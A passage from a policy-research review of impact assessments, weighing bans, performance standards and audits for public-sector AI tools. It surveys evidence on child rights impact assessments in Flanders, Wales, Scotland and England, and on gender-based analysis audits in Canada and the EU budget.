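Specialist staff inside each agency can object before there is anything to assess. A statistician on the fraud team can say in the first meeting that nationality is a bad input, whereas an equality body might not learn that it was used until a year later. The Commission's department for international partnerships has hired its own gender experts, and Mergaert and Minto recommend that other departments do the same. But specialists work for the agency they are supposed to restrain. The diversity officers Edelman studied often had no power, and the head of the Commission's equality unit lost her post. Outsiders also learn nothing from the specialists unless the agency publishes their advice.

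Outright bans avoid the problem of agencies judging their own systems, at least for the practices they cover. The EU's AI Act prohibits systems that infer people's emotions from biometric data at work and in education, except for medical or safety reasons. A school therefore doesn't have to weigh the benefits of such a system against pupils' rights, and no other agency has to persuade the school not to use one. But bans suit only uses that lawmakers are confident are bad. They don't suit fraud detection, for example, because few people would ban all of it.

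A performance standard instead allows a tool if it meets a test. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (Mukundan, Gupta and Banerjee, 2026) proposes something close to this. An institution would state exactly what it claims to learn about a person from the system's output. It would then show that the system measures that thing, that the evidence supports the conclusion, and that the conclusion holds for the people concerned. An independent reviewer would check this. If the evidence fell short, the institution would have to narrow the use, find more evidence, withdraw the claim or reconsider past decisions.

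Their example is a hiring model that accurately predicts how long people stay in a job. An employer who reads a low score as a sign of laziness has gone beyond the evidence, since people also leave because of bad conditions or better offers. Fraud models have a related problem. An agency knows the truth mostly about people it chose to investigate, so good results on those cases may not hold for everyone else. This is why Försäkringskassan's random sample was so useful. The proposal puts the burden of proof on the agency, whereas an ordinary assessment lets it proceed after describing the risks. But the agency still writes the first draft, and someone must decide how much evidence is enough. An accuracy standard also doesn't determine whether the state should profile parents of sick children at all.

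An independent auditor can examine what a tool actually did by testing real cases, without relying on the ministry's forecast. With a broad mandate, the auditor can cover privacy, equality and children together. Lighthouse and Svenska Dagbladet in effect did this for the Swedish model. But audits usually come after people have been harmed, and they require data that agencies may refuse to share. Their findings also need consequences. When ISF found unequal treatment in 2018, the agency simply disagreed. Waldman lists "toothless" audits among the symbols of compliance, so an audit that only confirms that the right documents exist would repeat the problem it was meant to solve.

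### A duty with a cost attached

A third group accepts most of the sceptics' account of how departments behave, but thinks it applies only to mandates without enforcement. In this group's view, an assessment changes decisions only where someone outside the department can impose consequences for ignoring it. A court might block the project, a central reviewer might return the study, or a budget office might withhold the money.

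Ireland's experience offers some support for binding rules. According to the Scottish Government review, legal challenges to poor environmental assessments of plans, together with pressure from the Environmental Protection Agency, brought more sectors into the process and made them more open to it. By contrast, the Commission's gender policy was mandatory in principle but had no incentives or sanctions, and it was weakly established after 25 years. Pollack and Hafner-Burton's comparison of EU mandates, covered in a later section, also supports binding rules.

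Judges are outsiders with power, yet the American ones still deferred to symbols of compliance. A department that fears a court will write an assessment to satisfy the court, perhaps a longer one. So the outsider has to care about what happened to people and know enough to question the figures. Several of the critics' alternatives could supply such an outsider, and an assessment would provide material to examine. The conditional view is therefore compatible with a regulator, a central unit or an auditor, and it mainly rules out a duty to write assessments without such an outsider to review them.

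The three views predict different things about the record of past mandates:

| | Advocates | Sceptics | Conditional view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completion | High once the law requires it | High on paper, with many one-line findings of no impact | High where someone checks, patchy elsewhere |
| Timing | Mostly early enough to change the plan | Mostly after the real decision | Early only where a late study can stop or delay approval |
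| Admitted harms | Common and specific | Rare, minor or vague | More common where a reviewer can reject the study |
| Changed decisions | Regular, and more frequent as habits form | Rare, and mostly changes the department wanted anyway | Concentrated where ignoring the study has a cost |
| Other agencies' involvement | Early advice that the department uses | A late request for comments, or none | Real where the other agency can block or appeal |

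## Child rights impact assessments: were they done in time, and did they change decisions?

Flanders, the Dutch-speaking part of Belgium, began assessing how its laws would affect children in 1997, before any other government. Several others followed, so the predictions of advocates and sceptics can now be compared with almost thirty years of practice. But *Ex ante Children's Rights Impact Assessment of Economic Policy* (Hoffman, 2020), which compares seven states that have tried child rights impact assessments at some level of government, found only a few detailed studies to draw on.

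### How many assessments governments did

The figures in the table come mainly from Hoffman, Desmet's talk *The child and youth impact report (JoKER) in Flanders*, and Payne's 2017 review for Unicef UK, *Child Rights Impact Assessment (CRIA)*, which predates her 2020 European review. For the 2017 review, Payne read the published assessments from England and Scotland and questioned 11 officials, researchers and advocates.

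| Government | What required the assessments | Number found | Evidence on their quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flanders | A law, since 2001 | 19 in 2010–11, about 19% of draft decrees (government bills) | Evaluation in 2012, using documents, an online survey, focus groups and expert advice |
| Wales | A scheme that ministers must keep under a 2011 law | About 260 from 2012 onwards | Evaluation in 2015 and a legal study in 2018 |
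| England | A minister's promise in 2010 | 5 by May 2017 | Payne's reading of all five |
| Scotland, before its legal duty | Government policy, since 2015 | 18 by May 2017 | Payne's reading of all 18 |
| Sweden | A national strategy, since 1999 | No count | One study, in 2001 |

The Flemish figure may not indicate poor compliance. Flanders requires a JoKER, its child and youth impact report, only when a government bill directly affects people under 25, and many bills don't. The evaluators also found general regulatory assessments that discussed children without using the JoKER label. Accounts differ on the dates of the bills. Payne's 2020 review puts them in 2011–12, which is probably when the evaluators did their work. Desmet's dates are more reliable because she was one of the evaluators.

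Wales clearly did the most assessments. Payne reported about 260 by mid-2017, and Hoffman gives the same number for the period up to 2018, so the total by then was probably higher. England did five in seven years, or roughly one for every 25 government bills, since Parliament passes 15 to 20 a year. Parliament's human rights committee complained that departments had not assessed bills with a large effect on children, including those on legal aid and welfare reform.

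Even governments with a duty to carry out assessments failed to assess some of their most important decisions. When Covid-19 reached Wales in 2020, the government closed schools and nurseries, restricted contact with family and friends, and withdrew many services that children relied on. The duty covered these measures, but Hoffman found that the government had not completed an assessment of any of them. Children's organisations said that ministers therefore failed to foresee the most serious harms and were slow to put them right. The emergency was a good reason for a late assessment, but a weaker one for having none after several months. Similarly, Ireland's government said in 2005 that child impact statements would be central to its work on children's rights, but after the country's debt crisis it cut public services without doing any.

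None of the national governments in Hoffman's comparison had applied CRIA to its own budget. Flemish law exempts budget decrees, and when the evaluators discussed including them, officials worried that they didn't have the capacity to do so. The Welsh template had a question about money, but officials regarded it as something to consider after they had settled the policy. The combined assessment of the Welsh budget for 2020–21 left out the children's part.

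### Why so many came late

*Walking a tight rope* (Desmet, Op de Beeck and Vandenhole, 2015) describes the first in-depth evaluation of the Flemish JoKER. According to Payne's summary, in most cases officials wrote the JoKER at the end of the process, to comply with the rules. The 2015 Welsh evaluation also found that many assessments came late. England's five assessments appeared alongside bills, so officials would have written them after ministers had made the main decisions.

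The Children's Commissioner for Wales gave Payne an example. The Welsh Government planned to fund childcare for three- and four-year-olds with working parents. Its assessment correctly found that these children would benefit, but did not mention children whose parents had no job. The government published the assessment with the bill, after it had fixed the limits of the policy. The commissioner thought an earlier assessment could have led ministers to include more children. That is possible, but ministers may have chosen the limit on purpose because they wanted to help parents into work.

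Officials said they started late because they were short of time and money, and many were nervous about consulting children. In Wales, proposals also took weeks to pass through the government's layers of approval. Some officials held back the assessment until the public consultation had ended, to include the responses and finish the document properly, so the public had no chance to comment on it. In Finland, a government handbook advises officials to reserve about 1 per cent of a project's budget for predicting its effects on children, but the children's ombudsman reports that lack of resources is still the most common excuse for not doing an assessment.

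Some assessments were done early. Wales published a CRIA with its consultation paper on reorganising local government, while ministers were still considering different options. In it, officials warned that restructuring could temporarily disrupt services and asked readers to point out other harms. Some people in Wales also told Payne they thought officials were starting assessments earlier than they used to.

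Since 2013, the Canadian province of New Brunswick has required every proposal for a law or policy that goes to Cabinet to include a summary of its effects on children's rights, and ministers can ask for the full assessment. This should ensure that ministers have the assessment before they decide. But Hoffman found that officials in New Brunswick, like those in Flanders and Wales, often knew little about children's rights and neglected to consult children. In Wales, ministers often see only a few lines stating that officials have considered the Convention, so they may not know what the assessment found even when it is ready in time.

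### Assessments that found only benefits

All 18 of the early Scottish assessments predicted a positive or neutral effect on children. This is partly expected because ministers rarely set out to harm children and Scottish officials had begun with policies that affected children directly. But several of the 18 stopped at the screening stage. One, on freedom of information, stopped there on the grounds that the change would affect only a few children, though a change that affects few children can still affect them badly.

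According to Hoffman, Sylwander found in 2001 that Swedish officials also tended to predict only good effects and seldom criticised their own plans. In Flanders, the JoKERs were weakest on alternatives to the government's plan and on ways to prevent harm, and many treated everyone from babies to 25-year-olds as one group. Payne also cites a 2019 study of the social impact assessments attached to Finnish bills, in which Rantala and colleagues criticised the assessments' emphasis on "unrealistic" benefits and found that none of them used evidence from consulting the people affected.

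Payne described England's five assessments as "narrations" rather than "examinations". The most complete was for the Children and Social Work Bill, which would have let councils seek exemptions from children's legislation to try new ways of working. The assessment did not address the obvious question of whether children in those areas would lose protections that children elsewhere kept. Instead, it assured readers that the power was meant to improve outcomes for vulnerable children. Parliament later voted out the exemption clauses, partly because the government had so little evidence for them. A weak assessment could help critics by exposing such a lack of evidence, but Payne does not report that anyone used this one that way.

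People she interviewed offered an explanation for why the assessments were so positive. If officials have to publish an assessment early, they have a strong reason to predict benefits, because no minister wants to announce a policy alongside a list of ways it could hurt children. Officials can avoid this problem by completing the assessment after the decision, but then it can't influence what is decided. If the assessment stays private, officials can be frank with the minister, but outsiders can't check whether they were or whether the minister took any notice.

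The UN Committee on the Rights of the Child wants governments to publish their child rights impact assessments in some form, yet most governments that do them appear to keep them as confidential advice. Payne calls this a "genuine dilemma". Selbst's two aims for AI assessments conflict here, because privacy helps early reflection while publication helps create a public record. A welfare ministry assessing a fraud model would face the same choice, and could also argue that publishing the details would help fraudsters.

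It is hard to know whether private assessments are more honest, because researchers can mostly read only the published ones and have to rely on what officials and children's commissioners say about the others. Privacy is also hard to guarantee. Some education officials in Wales showed drafts to an advisory group that included the children's commissioner's office and Unicef. The officials feared that a freedom of information request might reveal the group's influence, so members had to return the copies straight away and had little chance to study them.

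As a compromise, a government can keep early drafts private and publish the assessment with the consultation paper or the bill. Some Scottish teams have instead published assessments as "work in progress" and added dated updates, which would at least let outsiders notice if a harm disappeared from the document. One of Payne's interviewees suggested giving the work to a team of children's rights experts separate from the officials who develop the policy. The experts would have less reason to defend the policy, though they would still work for the same government.

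### Scotland's move from a policy to a law

Scotland is a rough test of whether a legal duty improves assessments, because its government did them voluntarily from 2015 and has had to do them by law since 16 July 2024. Under section 17 of Scotland's *United Nations Convention on the Rights of the Child (Incorporation) (Scotland) Act* (2024), ministers must write and publish a child rights and wellbeing impact assessment (CRWIA) for every government bill and most statutory instruments. They must also do one for strategic decisions about children's rights and for any decision to restrict in-person teaching because of coronavirus, a kind of measure that Wales did not assess. Section 17 sets no standard of evidence, does not require ministers to consult children, and does not let an outside body send back a poor assessment.

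*Proposal for the Children’s Rights Scheme* (Don-Innes, 2025), the children's minister's plan for carrying out the Act, defines strategic decisions as high-level ones, normally about priorities, resources and how to deliver a policy. The annual budget counts, but routine or operational decisions usually don't, so officials could easily conclude that buying a particular AI tool needs no assessment. The government itself monitors the quality of the assessments and invites comments from people who read them on its website.

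Scotland's assessment of its 2025–26 budget found no major negative effects on children's rights. The Scottish Human Rights Commission's *Requested Feedback on the Scottish Budget 2025 to 2026* (2025) calls this "fundamentally flawed and inaccurate". It points to real-terms cuts in council funding, long waits for mental health care, fuel poverty, and a growing number of children in temporary housing. This is partly a disagreement about how much the government should spend, which no assessment could settle. But an assessment that plays down a cut in council funding gives little help to anyone deciding whether to make it.

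The Commission's complaints about the process resemble those made in Flanders and Wales. The government called a September 2024 statement a pre-budget statement, but the Commission said it mostly justified spending cuts that ministers had already made. Officials consulted two established youth bodies, whose members are often used to being consulted, and gave no evidence of systematically seeking the views of disabled children, refugees or children in poverty. The assessment left each part of government to monitor the effects but did not explain how.

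A year later, in March 2026, the children's rights alliance Together finished a review of ten Scottish assessments. *External review of Scottish Government Child Rights and Wellbeing Impact Assessments (CRWIAs)* (Yuen, 2026) summarises the results. The government picked five, and Together picked the other five to cover a range of departments, issues that children had raised, subjects on which it had evidence, and its members' priorities. Two reviewers separately scored each assessment against the Convention and the government's own quality indicators, then agreed on common definitions before settling the scores.

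The reviewers found real strengths. Most of the assessments explained the proposal well and identified the relevant rights, and many drew on evidence from a wide range of sources. Several included good plans for monitoring the effects. But all ten had the same four gaps:

- They did not consider whether the proposal came within the scope of the 2024 Act, which affects whether children can seek a remedy if it breaches their rights.
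- They cited no data broken down by group, such as disabled children or children in poverty.
- They did not discuss how the proposal could advance children's rights over time, as the Convention expects.
- They did not explain how children, their families or their representatives could hold the government to account for harm.

The missing data is probably the most serious of these gaps for finding hidden harms. A policy can help children on average while hurting some of them, just as a fraud model can be accurate overall and still flag too many women. The government's template has no questions on any of the four subjects, and officials mostly kept to the questions they were given. That makes the gaps fairly easy to fix, but it also suggests officials seldom look beyond the form.

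The review doesn't settle whether the law improved assessments. The sample of ten was small, and neither half was chosen at random. The government had an obvious reason to choose good examples. At least one of the ten, on the 2024–25 budget, concerned spending plans that ministers had made before the duty began. Voluntary assessments were already becoming more common. There had been 18 by May 2017, and shortly before the duty began, University of Edinburgh students reviewed 72 national ones, according to Together's *From theory to practice* (2024).

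Together also gave its full report to the government in confidence, so the publication dilemma applies even to reviews of assessments. The government does not seem to have published a response. Together plans another review in early 2027, which could check whether the template has changed.

The Scottish form records when officials first contacted the central CRWIA team, which should make late assessments easier to spot. In the Scottish Government's *Human Rights Tracker Scotland* (2026), an assessment of a project run by the government's human rights office, that date is March 2025. Officials signed the assessment off in January and February 2026, so they had evidently thought about it for most of a year. A human rights office is perhaps less likely than any other to leave an assessment until the end, so dates from the transport or finance departments would be more informative.

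### Help from outside the department

In Flanders, assessments seldom gave departments knowledge they lacked, which is a benefit advocates hope for. Officials could consult outside experts, but Payne reports that they rarely did, although every branch of the administration was supposed to have a contact person for children's rights. The government's Youth Division gives an opinion on JoKERs and checks a department's reasons for not doing one. This is more scrutiny than most governments have, but the evaluators still recommended a dedicated JoKER unit.

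Elsewhere, officials relied mainly on small central teams. In 2017 Scotland's team was one full-time post shared by two people. These teams find it hard to criticise an assessment because they depend on the goodwill of the colleagues who wrote it. One person in Scotland told Payne that "too harsh a scrutiny will put people off".

Another Scottish interviewee said that the assessments combat "working in silos" and help officials see how their plans fit with other policies. The best evidence for this is a review of Scotland's age of criminal responsibility, then eight. In November 2015 the government asked an advisory group to consider raising it to 12. The group included the police, social workers, a victims' charity, local government and the children's commissioner, and it wrote the impact assessment alongside its own report. Each of these bodies knew something that justice officials might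 not have, and they contributed before the policy was decided. But by mid-2017 this was still the only Scottish assessment that outside organisations had led.

### Cases in which an assessment may have changed a decision

The advisory group's assessment recommended asking children directly, and in June and July 2016 officials held events with children who had been in trouble with the law at an early age and with child victims of crime. In December the government announced that it would legislate to raise the age to 12. The assessment probably did not decide this, because the government had set up the group to consider exactly this change, and 95 per cent of respondents to a public consultation wanted an age of 12 or higher. The assessment had more effect on how officials worked. They later consulted children about police stop and search powers, and one of Payne's interviewees doubted that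 this would have happened otherwise.

Two other Scottish assessments seem to have led to small improvements. One covered a new procedure for health service complaints. Officials held a workshop, which produced recommendations on guidance about consent and on letting people complain through social media. They also noticed that nobody knew how many complaints came from children, and the government promised to collect children's views of the health service routinely. The other assessment, on guidance for planning children's services, led to a promise of pilot projects on involving children in local decisions. Both policies already favoured children, and neither assessment made the government give up anything it wanted.

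Bulgaria has the clearest example of an assessment that changed a law. Its ombudsman assessed how to provide personal assistance for disabled children, and reports that the recommendations led to these children being included in a new Act. The ombudsman is describing the office's own success, and Payne cites no independent study of it. The ombudsman also told Payne that the Bulgarian government's own assessments are usually a formality without any real depth.

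An independent assessment can also identify serious problems and still make no difference. In 2012 the children's commissioner in Northern Ireland hired two researchers from the University of Ulster to assess a welfare reform bill, because the government's draft equality assessment had ignored children. They found that some of the proposals would seriously compromise children's rights. The minister promised to take the findings seriously, but the final equality assessment contained nothing more about children. The minister did not have to accept the findings or explain why they made no difference.

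In 2006–07, Unicef and Save the Children UK assessed a proposal to raise the price of electricity in Bosnia-Herzegovina. They used existing statistics and talked to people affected, including children. They found that schools and hospitals would also have to pay the higher price, which could harm education and health care as well as family budgets. Officials who looked only at household bills could easily have missed this. But Hoffman does not report that the assessment changed the price, and there is no sign that the government later assessed other economic policies.

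Two New Zealand city councils tried assessments at about the same time, and Mason and Hanna compared them in 2009. Auckland assessed plans for developing the inner city. The council started early, had enough money, good information and political support, and thought carefully about how to involve children. Manukau's assessment of its waste plans never got past the scoping stage. Mason and Hanna blamed competing demands on resources and the council's failure to make the assessment a required part of its work. The subject may also have mattered, since it is easier to see how a city centre affects children than how rubbish collection does. Auckland's assessment made children's views more visible, and people who took part told the evaluators that it had changed how they thought about children and worked with them, though these changes in attitude may or may not have affected what the council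 built.

Wales planned to ban the physical punishment of children and explicitly described the bill as a way to protect their rights. The Welsh children's commissioner similarly thought this unlikely to have happened without the habit of using rights-based language, which CRIAs had helped to spread. This could be true, but a government that wants to ban smacking would probably care about children's rights anyway.

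Bodies outside the responsible department, such as an ombudsman, a charity or an advisory group, wrote most of the assessments that found a serious problem or led to a change. Outside bodies are freer to be critical, but they also had to persuade the government to listen, and in Northern Ireland they failed.

### Effects on children

Payne reviewed the literature in 2020 and found no published study that showed a clear causal link between an assessment and later effects on children. This is partly because few governments have good measures of whether children enjoy their rights, and partly because new laws take effect slowly and often change along the way. Also in 2020, Hoffman called for research on whether these assessments influence economic policy at all and whether children are better off as a result. There is better evidence that doing an assessment makes officials more aware of children's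 rights, particularly when the officials talk to children directly.

The newer work from Scotland does not fill this gap. Together's reviewers scored the assessments' quality, but a good score doesn't show that a minister changed a policy or that a child benefited. The government has promised some of the missing research. Don-Innes's plan commits it to case studies of how far children's rights are driving decisions in some key areas, and to exploring ways to measure whether children can use their rights, starting with those who come into contact with the justice system.

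## Gender mainstreaming: what auditors and researchers found

Public auditors can see more of a government's assessments than outside researchers can. Canada's Auditor General can read many of the confidential documents that officials write for ministers, and has examined the government's gender analysis three times. The European Court of Auditors, which checks the EU's spending, has examined how the European Commission considered gender in about two-thirds of the EU budget. Both auditors had good evidence on whether officials did the analysis, less on whether it changed anything, and almost none on whether women or men were better off.

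### How gender analysis enters Canadian decisions

Canada accepted the Beijing commitment to gender analysis in 1995, but its departments could ignore it for two decades. In 2005 and 2006 the government confirmed that departments should do the analysis and that central agencies should check it, but did not require it. Status of Women Canada, which promoted the analysis, had no authority to enforce it. In 2011 the government renamed it Gender-based Analysis Plus (GBA Plus), to cover factors such as age, ethnicity and disability as well as sex.

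The analysis reaches ministers mainly through memoranda to cabinet, Treasury Board submissions and the annual budget. In a memorandum to cabinet, a minister asks colleagues to support a policy. Analysts in the Privy Council Office, which serves the cabinet, review the draft. In a Treasury Board submission, a minister seeks approval for a programme's design, delivery and costs, and the Treasury Board Secretariat reviews the submission. The table follows the timeline in the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Follow-up on Gender-Based Analysis Plus* (2022).

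| Year | What the government began to require |
|---|---|
| 2016 | GBA Plus in every memorandum to cabinet and Treasury Board submission, though guidance on submissions did not always say so clearly |
| 2017 | A statement from senior managers that the memorandum contains the analysis |
| 2018 | By law, a yearly public analysis of how existing programmes affect gender and diversity, with the content left largely to the minister |
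| 2019 | An instruction to every minister to consider GBA Plus in decisions; that year's budget was also the first to apply it to all new measures |

Canada is therefore a rough test of what a duty adds, because auditors looked at the system twice before 2016 and once afterwards.

### Canada before the duty

In 2009 Sheila Fraser, then the Auditor General of Canada, examined gender-based analysis in seven departments. Only Indian and Northern Affairs Canada had a complete system for doing it, and Transport Canada and Veterans Affairs Canada had none (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, *Gender-Based Analysis*, 2009).

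Her staff also reviewed 68 recent initiatives from these departments, and Fraser gave the results to a parliamentary committee (openparliament.ca, *Evidence of meeting #24 for Status of Women*). Officials could show that they had used a gender analysis in only four initiatives. In 30 others, they had analysed the effects on women and men but could not show that they had considered those effects when developing the policy. In 26, there was no evidence that anyone had thought about gender. Fraser did not describe the other eight. More than half of the memoranda to cabinet, and over a third of the Treasury Board submissions, did not mention gender at all.

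The central agencies said they questioned departments about gender, but only in conversation or in confidential advice that Fraser was not allowed to see. She told the committee that she found this "hard to believe", and asked how senior managers could know that their staff did the work if there was "not even an e-mail". She recommended that the agencies keep written notes, and the government refused. Fraser thought the problem serious enough to raise in the opening message of her whole spring report, *Report of the Auditor General of Canada* (Office of the Auditor General of Canada, 2009).

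Missing records don't prove that officials ignored the analysis. At the same hearing Nicole Demers, an opposition MP, complained that the government's economic recovery plan had nothing designed to help women into work. She asked Neil Bouwer, the Privy Council Office's "champion" for gender analysis, whether he had advised something different. Bouwer replied that he could not discuss advice on any particular policy, so outsiders could not tell whether ministers had rejected good advice or never received any.

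Fraser's staff checked whether the analyses existed and whether officials had used them, but did not judge how good they were. The next auditors did. For the Office of the Auditor General of Canada's *Implementing Gender-Based Analysis* (2015), they took 16 initiatives from four departments, all of which they thought could affect women and men differently. They called an analysis complete if, before the decision, officials had done four things:

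- reviewed the relevant data and research
- considered the views of the women and men affected
- examined whether the differences they found mattered for the initiative
- proposed a response to those differences, or justified not having one

All 16 initiatives had some analysis, and eight had a complete one. For the other eight, officials told decision-makers without enough evidence that the initiative would not affect women and men differently.

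Industry Canada concluded that Computers for Schools, a programme that employs young interns to refurbish donated computers, had no important implications for gender equality. But the department's data showed that women made up less than 20 per cent of the interns, and published research described a shortage of women in computing. Officials working on a new loan for apprentices had so little time that they did the gender analysis after the government had decided on the policy. They noticed that fewer than 10 per cent of apprentices were women, but didn't examine why or suggest what to do about it.

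Cabinet papers are secret, so these officials did not have to worry about alarming the public. Half of them still reported no effects without checking properly. This weakens the argument that officials will be frank about harms if the government keeps their assessments private. A department that wants money or cabinet approval has a reason to avoid awkward findings even when only ministers will read them.

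All but one of the sets of documents in the new sample had a section on gender, which was progress since 2009. The comparison is rough because the sample was small and came from departments that had committed to doing the analysis. Only 25 of about 110 federal departments and agencies had made that commitment by 2013, although they accounted for about 60 per cent of spending.

The auditors named the lack of a mandatory requirement as one of the main barriers. Parliament's public accounts committee agreed unanimously and asked for a requirement by April 2017, according to a speech on openparliament.ca.

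### Canada after the duty

The 2022 audit covered April 2016 to January 2022. Auditors examined the Privy Council Office, the Treasury Board Secretariat and Women and Gender Equality Canada, the department that replaced Status of Women Canada. They did not score a new sample of analyses, so the audit can't show directly whether their quality had improved since 2015.

The central agencies couldn't show this either. The Secretariat reviewed 250 of the 366 submissions it received between September 2016 and June 2017, but never repeated the review. The Privy Council Office sampled memoranda three times, but too poorly to allow conclusions about any department.

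The Secretariat could approve a submission even if its gender analysis lacked data or a sound method. The Office of the Auditor General of Canada concluded that departments therefore had "little incentive" to improve. The Secretariat said its expectations depended on whether the effects could be foreseen and measured with existing methods and data before ministers had to decide. That is sensible for a single urgent proposal, but departments have little reason to collect data if missing data is always an acceptable excuse.

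Much of the government still lacked the data. Auditors looked at reports on 76 programmes and found that more than half had no defined data or did not report a plan for collecting it. The government had 43 indicators on its gender equality scorecard and could break down 38 of them by sex, seven for Indigenous people and none by disability, so it often had little data on the factors beyond sex and gender that the "Plus" in GBA Plus refers to. Many of the scorecard's targets were too vague for anyone to tell whether the government had met them.

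Analysts in the two central agencies read departments' analyses every week, so they were well placed to know which departments did them badly. But the central agencies did not always share what they learned with Women and Gender Equality Canada, which was responsible for training those departments and reporting on progress across government. The Secretariat said its judgements were mostly informal and undocumented, much as the central agencies had said in 2009.

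Women and Gender Equality Canada was also partly to blame. It did not use the tables on gender that departments already published, and relied instead on a voluntary survey whose results it published only once. In the 2021 survey, 77 per cent of respondents reported a lack of time or capacity. Only 39 per cent of departments said that, more than 60 per cent of the time, they did the analysis when they were first defining the problem. Departments reported these figures themselves, so the real ones could be worse.

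Nobody could say whether the policy had helped people. In 2019–20, departments chose which results to report, did not have to explain what they left out, and provided little or no analysis of outcomes. In an earlier audit of Canada's food system, three of the five programmes examined had not collected data from recipients on progress towards the programmes' gender and diversity goals.

### The government's promises and Parliament's follow-up

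The government agreed with every recommendation in the 2022 audit. Both central agencies promised to send Women and Gender Equality Canada their observations on departments' analyses once a year and to meet with it. They also agreed to give departments documented feedback, thirteen years after the government had refused to document these reviews. Most of the deadlines they set were in 2023.

The House of Commons Standing Committee on Public Accounts questioned officials in November 2023 and reported in February 2026. Seven of the eight recommendations in its *Follow-up Study of Gender Based Plus Analysis in the Government of Canada* (2026) are requests for progress reports by 30 June 2026 on matters the auditors had raised four years earlier. The committee also asked for a full government response.

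In its eighth recommendation, which is new, the committee asks the government to give Parliament the results of the gender analysis when it introduces a bill, while respecting cabinet secrecy. Officials told the committee that the analysis is part of the memorandum to cabinet and therefore secret, so MPs debating a bill have no right to read the analysis that was supposed to inform it. The exception for cabinet secrecy could therefore cancel most of the recommendation's benefit.

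The officials had a fair point about the difficulty of collecting data. Graham Flack, who led the Treasury Board Secretariat, said that it costs money and can invade people's privacy. He gave the example of the booking service for national park campsites. Asking applicants for their race and sexual orientation could help the government learn whether the service treats everyone equally, but some people would object to giving this information to reserve a campsite. A welfare ministry would have the same difficulty testing a fraud model for bias against a group, because it would need to know or estimate who belongs to that group.

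### The European Union's budget

The European Court of Auditors' *Gender mainstreaming in the EU budget* (2021) examined whether the European Commission had met its treaty duty to promote gender equality in its spending since 2014. It covered the Commission's strategy and staffing, its budget process, and five funding programmes that made up 66 per cent of the EU's budget for 2014–20. It excluded regulation, such as the EU's directive on work-life balance, and programmes aimed specifically at women.

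The auditors read eight impact assessments for these programmes, from two successive budget periods. One contained a limited gender analysis and another briefly described the situation of women in rural areas. For the later period, the Commission's guidelines let officials leave gender out if analysing it would not be "proportionate", and the assessments that left it out did not explain why. Across the Commission, only six of the 129 impact assessments that its internal quality board checked in 2017 and 2018 mentioned gender equality.

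Canadian officials could often blame missing data, but the Commission had less of an excuse. Its statistics office, Eurostat, holds 2,786 datasets on social policy, and about two-thirds of them have separate figures for women and men. The auditors found little sign that the Commission used such data systematically. In 2020 it described the balance of women and men in Erasmus+, the student exchange programme, as "excellent". It gave no figures, and its own study from the year before had found that significantly more women than men took part.

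Payments to farmers were the largest item, at more than €300 billion over seven years. The EU pays farmers by the area they farm, and women tend to have smaller farms. In Sweden, women made up 16 per cent of applicants in 2019 and received 7 per cent of the money. Swedish officials knew this and already analysed their national budget by gender, but they told the auditors that they could not correct the inequality because they were only carrying out a scheme set by EU law. The Commission, which proposes that law, did not know what share of the payments went to women.

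The Commission also made little use of its own experts. In 2019 the European Institute for Gender Equality, an EU agency, developed tools for analysing EU funds by gender, including a method for tracking spending on equality, which several countries had tested. The Commission strongly advised the Institute not to publish the tracking method, and at the same time set up its own group on the subject without the Institute.

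Officials did more where the law specified exactly what they had to do. For the EU's regional and social funds, a regulation required governments to consider gender when preparing, running and evaluating each programme. All 12 programmes that the auditors checked in Spain and Romania contained a gender analysis, but the governments' reports on them had no information on results. The Commission left the requirement out of its first proposal for the next budget period, and similar wording returned only in a later version.

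The auditors recommended that the Commission appoint staff for gender equality in every department and have its budget department lead the work. They also wanted the Commission to analyse how its funding programmes affect women and men, or explain why it had not. The remaining recommendations covered data, objectives, the tracking of spending, and checks on how countries used the EU's pandemic recovery money.

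### What the Commission did afterwards

The main result so far is a system for scoring spending. It is not entirely due to the audit, because the Commission had agreed to develop it in November 2020, before the audit came out. Spending scores 2 if gender equality is its main aim, 1 if equality is an important secondary aim, and 0 if the Commission expects no significant effect on equality. A score of 0* means the spending is likely to help but its effect is still unclear.

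The Commission initially marked 95 per cent of its 2021 spending as "unclear" in its effect on gender equality, according to the European Parliament's *2024 budget* (2025), a resolution on how the system had worked. It later reassessed all its spending from 2021 to 2024 with better data and concluded that 12 per cent had promoted gender equality, 83 per cent had no significant effect and 5 per cent remained unclear. The Commission now knows more about its spending, but by its own assessment, most of the money it had hoped would help women had no significant effect.

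The system has no score for spending that makes inequality worse, so a scheme that widened the gap between women and men would get a zero, the same as one with no effect. The Commission also assigns the scores after it has designed a programme, so they can't influence the design. The scores are useful for holding the Commission to account, but they don't replace an impact assessment.

Some members of the European Parliament wanted to attach consequences to the assessments. The budgetary control committee approved a text in the European Parliament's *Report on the 2024 budget* (2025) by 20 votes to 3, with 2 abstentions. The committee asked the Commission to ensure that no proposal became law if its impact assessment showed it would reduce gender equality, and asked for a legally binding minimum share of the budget for equality.

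The full Parliament softened both requests on 25 November 2025. In the final text, it asks the Commission to "carefully consider and minimise" negative effects, and the minimum share is no longer legally binding. Parliament also added, in a paragraph that mentions defence, that promoting gender equality should not reduce investment in critical sectors. Such resolutions don't bind the Commission, but the changes suggest that politicians who support assessments in general hesitate to let one block a policy they want.

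The law became somewhat stricter on 30 September 2024, when the EU's general spending rules began requiring programmes to take gender equality into account "where feasible and appropriate". This wording gives officials about as much discretion as "proportionate" did.

### Cases in which gender analysis may have changed something

The best documented Canadian case is the Family Violence Prevention Program, which funds 41 shelters and local prevention work for First Nations people living on reserves. The department responsible had analysed the programme by gender since 2006, and did so again in 2012 when it sought to renew the prevention funding. Officials noted that boys and men who witness violence are more likely to become victims or perpetrators later. The department then funded projects that involved men and boys in ending violence against women. Officials also noticed they lacked reliable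 data on reserves, and the department planned to count the women, men and children who used the shelters from 2015–16.

The Office of the Auditor General of Canada presents this as evidence that a complete analysis contributes to a programme. It may well be right, since the new projects addressed a specific finding and a programme built around shelters for women could easily have overlooked men and boys. But the department had also just evaluated the programme and consulted women's groups, so the idea could have come from that work instead. The auditors did not report whether violence fell. Gender was also central to this programme from the start, so it is a poor test of what happens in a transport or finance ministry.

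The same audit shows signs of other small changes. Officials identified differences between women and men in seven of the 16 initiatives and developed a response in six of those. This is a better rate than the 2009 figures would suggest, but officials may have done thorough work mainly when they were already willing to change something.

Politicians sometimes credit gender-based analysis with larger effects. At the 2023 hearing, the MP Iqra Khalid cited Bill C-75, which requires some people accused of violence against a partner to justify their release on bail. "To me, that's a result of" gender-based analysis, she said, according to openparliament.ca. She gave no evidence for this, and many people had other reasons to want tougher rules on domestic violence.

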